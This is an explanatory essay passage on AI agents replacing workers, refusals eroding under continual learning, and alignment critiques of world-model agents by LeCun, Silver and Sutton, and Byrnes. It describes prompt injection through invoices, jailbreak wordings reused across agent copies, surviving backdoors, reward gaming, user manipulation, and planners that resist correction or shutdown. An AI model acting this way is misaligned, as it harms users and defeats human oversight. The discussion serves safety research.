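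An agent that takes over a job also needs standing access to the firm's systems. A service that reads invoices receives a folder and returns a spreadsheet, so a mistake affects only the spreadsheet. The agent can log in to the accounts and the bank at any hour, so anyone who can get text in front of it, for example by sending an invoice with hidden instructions, may be able to redirect payments. The usual remedy is to restrict access, as developers do with sandboxes, but each restriction reduces how much of the job the agent can do. If the owner must approve every payment over $500, the firm is safer, but the owner has to do part of the job.

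Replacing many workers with copies of one agent makes their mistakes more likely to coincide. Suppose that a criminal sends 10,000 firms a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, and that one human clerk in a hundred would believe it. About a hundred firms lose money, and the other clerks raise the alarm. If copies of one agent do the job at all 10,000 firms, the notice may fool none of them or nearly all of them within the same hour. The average loss could be the same, but an insurer or a bank can absorb a hundred losses more easily than ten thousand. Hanson's economy would at least have had about a thousand different originals, whereas many of today's AI services run on the same few models. Copies are easier to correct, however, because the developer can fix them all at once, whereas someone would have to warn 10,000 human clerks separately.

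A firm that replaces a clerk with a software agent also loses someone who might have objected to wrongdoing. A clerk may refuse to backdate an invoice, or notice that a new supplier has the same address as the manager's brother. Neither is in her job description, so a company that lists her tasks to automate them will probably leave both out. Fraud in a large organisation usually needs the help of many such people, any of whom might stop it.

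Developers can train an agent to refuse illegal requests, and it might do so more consistently than a nervous employee. But the developer, or whoever last retrained the model, sets the same limits for every copy, whereas 10,000 clerks would each refuse slightly different requests. A manager who finds a wording that makes one copy comply can use it on all the others.

Critch and Krueger consider the extreme case, in which companies without human workers eventually run everything from mining to finance and trade with one another. People would then have nothing the machine economy needs and would lose their bargaining power. No single developer would have decided on this outcome, so no one would be responsible for making it safe. They think such an economy could endanger human survival through its waste and use of resources, unless the leading companies chose to protect people for reasons other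 than economic need. They also warn that people who no longer work may lose the skills to manage the dangerous technologies they have inherited.

This is possible, but Critch and Krueger do not estimate how likely it is. A smaller version could happen at the building firm much sooner. The owner can still switch the agent off, and so has control in Critch and Krueger's sense. But if nobody at the firm remembers how to pay the suppliers, switching it off stops the business, so the owner will hesitate. Hernández-Orallo and Vold advise that people should be able to remove an extender without disabling the user. This advice applies even more to a substitute.

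### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

METR's task-length measurements are the best-known evidence. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values, which METR had on its page in October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

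| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 80 percent horizon is more relevant to replacing a worker, and it has grown more slowly. Between the two Claude models, the 50 percent horizon rose about 2.4-fold and the 80 percent horizon about 1.4-fold, although the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be small. Even an 80 percent success rate is low for a job. An agent that does seven tasks a day, each with an independent 0.8 probability of success, would complete all seven on about one day in five.

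The two columns also suggest that agents don't make mistakes at a steady rate. If they did, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 12 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 3.9 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 70 minutes, and the other two models also fall well short of what a steady rate would give. These models seem to fail at a fair number of short tasks and complete some very long ones, so an employer can't make an agent reliable just by keeping its tasks short.

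METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

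The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models crossing this range of similarly difficult tasks.

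These figures all come mainly from tasks whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a result to reward, and much of a job, such as deciding which problem to work on, does not produce one quickly.

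AI companies also use their models for their own research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic does this and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

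Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is hard to reconcile with a company that moves 1.9 times as fast. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the 1.9 figure covers a whole year and the 12 figure covers only the newest model. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may speed up work that wasn't holding the company back. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks to further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

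Data from everyday work inside AI companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Naam compared METR's trend and well-known forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that real work is messier and that AI systems can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete in practice with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. His data leave out Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, and they may understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the tools. But an employer would want to know how often the systems fail in real use before replacing a worker, and on that measure they were well behind their benchmark scores.

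Agents in late 2026 can operate a computer and reason at length, so two of Aschenbrenner's three improvements have been achieved at least in part. The third, onboarding, has been harder to achieve. An agent can read the firm's files at the start of every session, but if the owner corrects a mistake on Monday and nobody adds the correction to the files, the agent may make the same mistake on Tuesday.

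## Systems that go on learning after release

An agent that does not learn after release may repeat a mistake its owner corrected the day before, but it remains the agent that the developer tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, lists the assessments a model accumulates over its working life: benchmark results, reports from testers who tried to make it misbehave, checks by companies that built products on it and, increasingly, an outside approval. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so they lapse when the weights change. According to the paper, this loss of certification is a bigger obstacle to continual learning than the cost of computation.

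*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that language models are largely static because training them on new tasks tends to damage their skill at old ones. Developers did not keep the parameters fixed mainly for safety, so safety practice relies on a technical limitation that many researchers are trying to remove.

### Conversations, notes and parameters

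Suppose the owner of the building firm tells the agent that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice. The agent can use this correction for the rest of the conversation, because it is part of the text the agent reads. The scaffolding can also save the correction as a note and add it to next week's prompt. Or someone can train the network on it, so that the agent can use it even when it isn't in the prompt.

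| Where the learning happens | What persists | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | Nothing after the conversation ends, unless software saves it | Anyone with the transcript | Start a new conversation |
| In stored notes | The notes, until someone deletes or rewrites them | The operator, who can read them but has to guess their effect | Delete a note or restore an older set; later notes based on it may remain |
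| In the parameters | The new parameters, until the next update | Whoever holds the model can see the numbers, but can't read off what it learned | Restore a saved copy, which loses everything learned since |

A change that lasts only as long as a conversation can still do harm. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a closed group of AI agents that at first refused dangerous instructions. As their conversation grew and came to outweigh the original rules, some of the agents went along with the instructions and justified doing so as "academic exploration".

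People can read an agent's notes, which makes them look safer, but agents often summarise their notes to save space and later summarise the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a preference can grow stronger with each round of summarising. "Pay this supplier early when cash allows" might become "pay this supplier early" and then "always pay this supplier first". The owner would understand each version, but would notice the change only by comparing the latest version with the original.

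Developers will probably combine these kinds of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that prompt-based methods adapt quickly to new situations but do worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts had changed, but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Updating parameters from everyday use is still mostly a research subject, although *CLaaS* (2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that trains a model on feedback from its work.

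### How new learning damages old

When a network trains on new examples, nothing in the calculation protects what its parameters did before. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

Even a toy network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can forget an old task when it learns a new one. Suppose the old task has a penalty of (*a* − 1)², and the network has learned it perfectly, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The new task has a penalty of (*a* + *b* − 3)². Both parameters affect this penalty equally, so training raises each by 1 and stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The network now does the new task perfectly, but its penalty on the old one has risen from 0 to 1. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 would have solved both tasks, but training missed that solution because it no longer included the old examples.

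One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training, but whoever updates a released model often lacks the original data. Another is to allow changes only where they do little damage. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) applies this idea to large networks. The weights in each layer form a matrix that amplifies some patterns, or directions, in its input strongly and others hardly at all. The paper's method, Subspace Tuning, freezes the strong directions and lets training alter only the weak ones. Models still learned new tasks well with up to 99 percent of the directions frozen, and the paper reports that forgetting almost disappeared in large models.

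*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to a more specific cause. Each training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next and lowers the probability of all others, so a token that never appears in the new text becomes less probable at every step. The adjustments that lower it are tiny, but the usual training algorithm rescales adjustments according to their recent size, which makes the tiny ones as large as any other. Correcting this removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the same parameters after training recovered less than 5 percent, so an operator who discovers the loss later can't simply patch it.

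### Two ways to keep a network learning

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own lessons. Their method, SEAL, runs in a loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program picks the lists that produced the best answers and trains the model to write more like them.

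Before training on the passage, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5 percent. Adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7 percent, and to 47.0 percent after the model had two rounds of practice at writing them. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3 percent. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which taught models twenty facts in sequence, likewise found that varied examples did more than strict repetition to help them use a new fact.

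SEAL is slow because it has to train and test a model to try out each list. This takes 30 to 45 seconds per list, and each round of practice used 250 lists. The model's accuracy on earlier passages also gradually fell as the researchers gave it new ones. The reward counts only correct answers about the passage, so a list that happened to weaken the model's refusals would score just as well.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, redesigned the network itself. They compare today's language models to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. In a transformer, the attention mechanism responds afresh to every token, while the feed-forward blocks, which store knowledge from pretraining, never change afterwards. Their design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that change at different rates. A block with interval *C* collects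 corrections over *C* tokens and then applies them together:

new parameters = old parameters − the sum of *η*ₜ*g*ₜ over those tokens,

where *g*ₜ is the correction from token *t* and *η*ₜ sets how large a step to take. Fast blocks pick up new material and soon lose it. Slow blocks keep it longer, so knowledge that one block has overwritten may survive in another.

In one test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The standard model translated far worse than when it had learned each language separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost recovered the performance seen with separate learning. A Hope model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.0 on common tests of language and reasoning, against 53.4 for a comparable transformer. But on a test of finding specific items in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8 and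 a transformer scored 61.4.

Whether such a network undermines a safety test depends on which blocks reset. In one variant, blocks return to their starting values when a text ends, so changes last no longer than a conversation. If changes persist, training and use become one continuous process, so there is no finished model to test.

### What happens to refusals

A model also learns its refusals through training, so further training can damage them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had made up itself. Some had started as base models, which had little safety training to lose, so a more telling case is SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and trains on tasks based on its recent failures. In the paper's examples, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before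 the training, but followed the instructions and clicked on the sites afterward.

An agent can also start refusing fewer harmful requests while its parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues gave ordinary software problems to an agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked on them for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4 percent with the notes in its prompt. The share of requests that succeeded rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, because the agent with the notes neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases.

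An agent can also learn the wrong aim from its notes. A customer-service agent whose notes link refunds with good ratings may offer refunds nobody asked for. In 40 invented cases of this kind, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the notes themselves, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice.

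Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether the content of the notes was really to blame. Seven models gathered notes from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests with the three most relevant notes in the prompt. All seven carried out more of the requests than before. Since a longer prompt might have this effect whatever it contains, the researchers repeated the test on five models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes. These are the percentages of harmful web requests that succeeded:

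| Model | Without notes | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore mattered much more than their length. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to stop. However, part of the effect came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues read the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and attributed 18 to 39 percent of them, depending on the model, mainly to notes that had shown the agent the right output format. In those cases, the agent had previously been harmless because it got the format wrong.

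Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but agents then also refused more harmless requests. Bad behaviour can be harder to remove than good behaviour. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which backdoors (harmful behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) survived later safety training.

### Goal drift and the ARC-AGI scores

Goal drift, one of the risks that Google DeepMind deferred in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, would be a deeper change. An AI that reasons for long enough might improve its concepts, and a goal that depends on the old concepts may then mean something else. A person who lives to please the gods would have a similar problem if they concluded that no gods exist. More generally, DeepMind wrote that what a model learns while running could change its abilities and tendencies so much that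 its safety training no longer holds. DeepMind distinguished goal drift from cases where training instilled the wrong goal and an unfamiliar situation exposes it. Its plan does cover those cases.

DeepMind deferred work on goal drift because learning at run time seemed much too weak to cause it. It cited a 2020 forecast that AI would lag behind people at this kind of learning for a long time, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests the same skill with puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It added that today's networks give up some capacity for long step-by-step computation to train faster, so strong reasoning at run time might require a new architecture. It asked for continued monitoring of run-time learning so that people would notice if goal drift became more plausible.

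In the version of ARC-AGI that DeepMind cited, an AI sees a few worked examples of a grid puzzle and has to solve another. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the ability DeepMind wanted to watch. It places an AI in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the AI has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent under the same conditions.

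The widely quoted figure of 99.9 percent for Astra came from a run with different software around the model. The standard software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from similar changes. How well a model learns at run time therefore depends partly on the memory engineers build around it, which they can change without retraining it.

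DeepMind's condition for revisiting goal drift has been met. It asked people to watch learning at run time, and the score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and harder test from the series it cited, rose eightfold between two OpenAI models. But ARC-AGI-3 tests only whether a system can learn a small game and discover what counts as winning, which is narrower than the risk. An AI could win every game without its concepts or goals changing outside the games.

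The argument from architecture has also weakened. Behrouz and colleagues at Google designed Hope partly to overcome the same limit on step-by-step computation, but so far they have shown results only for fairly small models. In the same year, SEAL came close to editing its own parameters, something DeepMind had not expected AI to do in the foreseeable future. SEAL's model wrote its own training data and, in some experiments, chose the training settings, although a separate program changed the parameters.

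The experiments with notes are a stronger reason to reopen the question than the ARC-AGI scores. DeepMind assumed that run-time learning would have to become much more powerful before it threatened safety training. But Qwen3-Coder's refusals fell by nearly half after it read its own advice on fixing software, a change that required no new concepts. This is an example of DeepMind's more general worry, that learning during use could undo safety training, even if one calls it a change of habit rather than of goals.

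### Keeping the tests up to date

Freezing every model would avoid some of these problems. However, *Position* (2026) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning in use, and points out that a fixed system gets worse as the world changes. An agent that stopped learning in 2024 would not know about the invoice frauds of 2026. This is a good reason to update systems, but developers could make the updates themselves and test each one before anybody uses it.

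If systems learn in use, testers can repeat their tests after each change. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, says that testers then need a broad set of tests to establish both how capable the new version is and what has changed since the starting version. This requires far more testing when every customer's copy learns separately. If an agent misbehaves in one case in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For 10,000 firms whose agents change daily, that would be 30 million trials a day.

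*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests a less demanding routine. Developers keep a collection of past failures and test each new version against it. They release the version to a few users first, after deciding what would make them withdraw it. They treat new notes and prompts as updates too. This slows improvement, and tests based on old failures may miss new kinds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends also running the changed system alongside the old one for a while before giving it full control. It warns that a system can adapt successfully to new conditions and become unsafe in the process.

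Developers can also restrict what learning may change, as Subspace Tuning does. *In-Cell Learning* allows only updates that leave the released file the same, and offers a proof that training cannot leave the permitted range. But a model that has learned something will behave differently, so earlier test results may no longer describe its behaviour even though the file is the same. Tighter limits also leave less room to learn. A method that preserves old skills may not preserve refusals, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* calls for measuring safety separately from ability after every update.

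When an update goes wrong, the operator can return to an earlier version if someone saved one. Doing so discards everything useful the agent has learned since, and it doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. The operator also has to know how far back to go. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without anything unusual at any single step. It cites a simulation in which behaviour had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats this as a rough figure. An agent that handles 50 invoices a day would reach that number in 20 working days, so an operator that keeps backups for only two weeks might have no sound version left.

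*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes that the strictness of these checks can depend on what the agent can do. If the building firm's agent only reads invoices, it could use the owner's corrections immediately, but if it can also send money, someone would have to test them first.

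## Agents that plan with a world model and a built-in objective

An agent that learns from its owner's corrections usually still starts as a network that predicts human text, and most of its knowledge and behavior come from that text. Some prominent AI researchers doubt that building on text prediction can go much further. They want agents that learn by watching the world or acting in it, and choose actions by predicting the results and scoring them against an objective.

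The world model predicts what a series of actions will lead to. Yann LeCun, who proposed one of these designs as Meta's chief AI scientist, described its role this way in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering. Engineers have controlled machines with hand-written models of this kind since the 1950s. More recently, machines have learned their own models. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned.

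Household tasks, unlike games, don't come with a score, so somebody has to write a household robot's objective. The dispute over the safety of these designs is mostly about whether anyone knows how to write one.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems go through millions of practice runs and are still less reliable. He suggests that the teenager already has a world model, and so knows without trying it that taking a bend too fast ends badly. His design has six modules:

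| Module | What it does | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from sensors | Learned |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a series of actions | Learned |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | The intrinsic cost is fixed; the critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost, is learned |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Partly learned |
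| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Changes constantly |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task at hand | LeCun leaves open how to build and train it |

The cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum,

*C*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + … + *u*ₖ*IC*ₖ(*s*) + *v*₁*TC*₁(*s*) + … + *v*ₗ*TC*ₗ(*s*),

where the *IC* terms are intrinsic costs, such as a low battery or a person in pain, and the *TC* terms come from the critic. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*.

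Suppose a robot has to bring hot tea to a woman on a sofa, and a small child is playing on the rug between them. Each second of delay costs 1 and spilling tea on someone costs 1,000. With these invented numbers, LeCun's procedure would go like this:

1. Perception turns the camera images into an internal description of the room.
2. The actor proposes going straight across the rug.
3. The world model predicts the next few seconds, including the chance that the child crawls into the robot's path.
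4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores. The direct route takes 5 seconds with a 10 percent chance of a spill, so its expected cost is 5 + 100 = 105.
5. The actor looks for something cheaper. Going around the rug takes 9 seconds with a 0.1 percent chance of a spill, which comes to 9 + 1 = 10.
6. The robot makes only the first move of the better plan, then looks again and plans afresh.
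7. Memory stores the states and their costs, and the critic later learns from them.

In step 5, the actor can calculate how a small change in the actions would change the cost, so it does not have to guess. A training algorithm similarly calculates how a small change in a parameter would change the penalty.

Planning like this is slow, and the agent can use its world model for only one task at a time. In LeCun's design, the agent therefore trains a faster module to imitate the plans it has worked out. The agent can then do familiar tasks without predicting or scoring anything.

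LeCun considers the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the next decades. The model has to allow for several possible futures and ignore what doesn't matter. A driver, for example, needs to predict what other cars will do but not how every leaf on the trees will move. His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two successive pieces of video, turns each into a compact description, and learns to predict the second description from the first. Because it never has to reproduce the video, it can drop details that nobody could predict.

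Training a JEPA only to predict well would fail, because it could describe every video with the same numbers and always be right. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that the training therefore also rewards descriptions that contain a lot of information about the video. Engineers could stack JEPAs to predict further ahead. The upper level might predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, while the lower level predicts the next movement of the ladle.

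### Fixed costs as guardrails

LeCun told a World Economic Forum audience that present AI is not very controllable, and he wants to build safety into the objective. On slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divided the objective into a task term, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrails, which are unchangeable terms that ensure safety, such as a penalty for spilling tea. In the 2022 paper, he wrote that neither learning nor outsiders should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

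In LeCun's design, a plan that breaks a guardrail gets a bad score no matter how the agent came up with it. This would address a weakness of language models, whose refusals are only learned habits.

But the fixed terms depend on modules that can change. The cost module scores predicted states, so if the world model estimates the risk of a spill on the rug at 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the direct route has a cost of 6 and the robot takes it. The configurator can also change the weights. If it cut the weight of the spill term to a hundredth of its value, the direct route would again have a cost of 6, and the detour about 9. A robot that acts by habit doesn't use the cost module at all. Designers could fix the weights of the guardrails and check habitual actions too, but fixing the cost would not make a learned world model reliable.

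### Rewards from the results of actions

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data gave AI broad abilities but also limited it, because an AI can't learn from people what nobody knows yet. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People improved on these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same.

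They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, as an early success. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software that checks formal proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have one long stream of experience instead of the short, separate conversations that today's chatbots have. A health agent, for example, could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months. Before recommending a gym, it would use its world model to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change, then correct the model when the real data came in.

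The reward would also come from results. In training on human feedback, a rater approves or rejects advice before anyone has followed it, so the system can't discover good advice that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. People can still supply these, for example by reporting that a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than by approving the recipe.

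A single fixed measure would make a poor assistant, so a second learning system would put the reward together. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might be

*r* = *w*₁ × sleep + *w*₂ × steps − *w*₃ × resting heart rate.

The agent learns to increase *r*, while the second system adjusts the weights *w* according to how satisfied the user is. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

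Silver and Sutton see this as a safety advantage because people could correct a bad reward step by step. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth making them. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that. They add that an agent that keeps learning can notice when it upsets people, and that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. This last point is weaker for AI research because many of its experiments run on computers.

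They also acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret once they have moved away from human ways of thinking.

### Brain-like AGI

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably combine a learned world model, planning and reinforcement learning. He calls such AI brain-like AGI because he thinks human brains work on the same principles. In his account, the brain has a learning part and a much smaller steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and acquires its knowledge during life. The steering part, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, making pain bad and making food good when one is hungry.

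Unlike Hanson's brain emulations, brain-like AGI would not copy any particular person. The learning part would train itself, but engineers would have to write the steering part, which corresponds to LeCun's intrinsic cost and Silver and Sutton's reward.

On safety, Byrnes claims only that there is probably a set of innate drives that would make this form of AI kind. His reason is that most people care about others as an end in itself, and he thinks something in the brain's innate drives must cause this. But nobody knows how those drives work in people. He also allows that kindness may require growing up with a human body, among people and at human speed, which would be impractical for an AI.

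### Why the objectives may not work

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first objects to the drives that LeCun suggests for a robot, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to find a way to recharge itself without permission, because people might not recharge it. Almost any goal gives a capable planner similar reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent people from changing its goals, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

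LeCun also suggests drives for kindness, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. He doesn't explain how to program them, so Byrnes worked out one possible version. People watch recordings from the robot's cameras and rate whether anyone is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. The network might then give its best score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on a constant supply of heroin, thanking the robot for it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily create such a scene, but he sees nothing in the design that rules it out.

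One could add this case to the training data, but the robot might find another. The frozen network has to score situations no rater has seen, and the critic has to score plans nobody has tried. The planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the best score, even if that score is a mistake. Suppose the cost module wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent. A planner that compares ten random plans per decision will come across such a plan about once in 100,000 decisions, but one that compares ten million will find about ten every time and may act on one of them.

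Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but the obvious ways to do it would also keep the AI from learning new things or inventing anything.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) makes a similar case against Silver and Sutton. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the weights does not help if every available setting has dangerous results. Byrnes imagines 100 measurements that the second system can combine in any way, and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit".

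Even a good reward might not produce the intended goal. A planning agent has to judge plans before it carries them out, so it relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's innate reward would favour the drug because it would feel good, but the person has learned to want to avoid addiction. Some people with alcohol problems even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes what their brain rewards. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer would not want an AI to rewrite its own reward.

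Programmers now deal with such failures by trial and error. If an agent does something unwanted, they switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to earn companies a lot of money. But a sufficiently capable planner would expect the correction and plan around it. It might behave well until people could no longer switch it off. Silver and Sutton's plan to correct the reward step by step would fail at the same point.

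### Replies

One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes as input the world model's internal description of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make one of the problems easier but would make the examples harder to label, because people would have to rate descriptions they can't read. He also asked how a fixed cost could keep working when the descriptions change as the world model learns.

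*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply, proposes changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objections. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a reader suggested training separate networks to translate the AI's internal descriptions into text. The world model could also learn slowly enough for people to adjust to it, perhaps with no major change in five years. This could keep the cost consistent with the descriptions, but the design would lose much of the fast learning that makes it attractive.

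LeCun has written on Twitter that alignment will be manageable and easier than many people claim, but that everything said about it is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether people who fear AIs that don't exist yet are describing the AIs or projecting their own fear of outsiders. Byrnes answered that Silver and Sutton predict in their own paper what such AIs will be able to do by reasoning about the AIs' algorithms, and that one can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

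Another reader wondered whether companies will have to stop AI from gaming its rewards before they can make it very capable. If so, they would develop alignment methods at the same time as AI became dangerous. Byrnes agreed that companies will probably fix the cheating they can see, but he, Silver and Sutton have in mind future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

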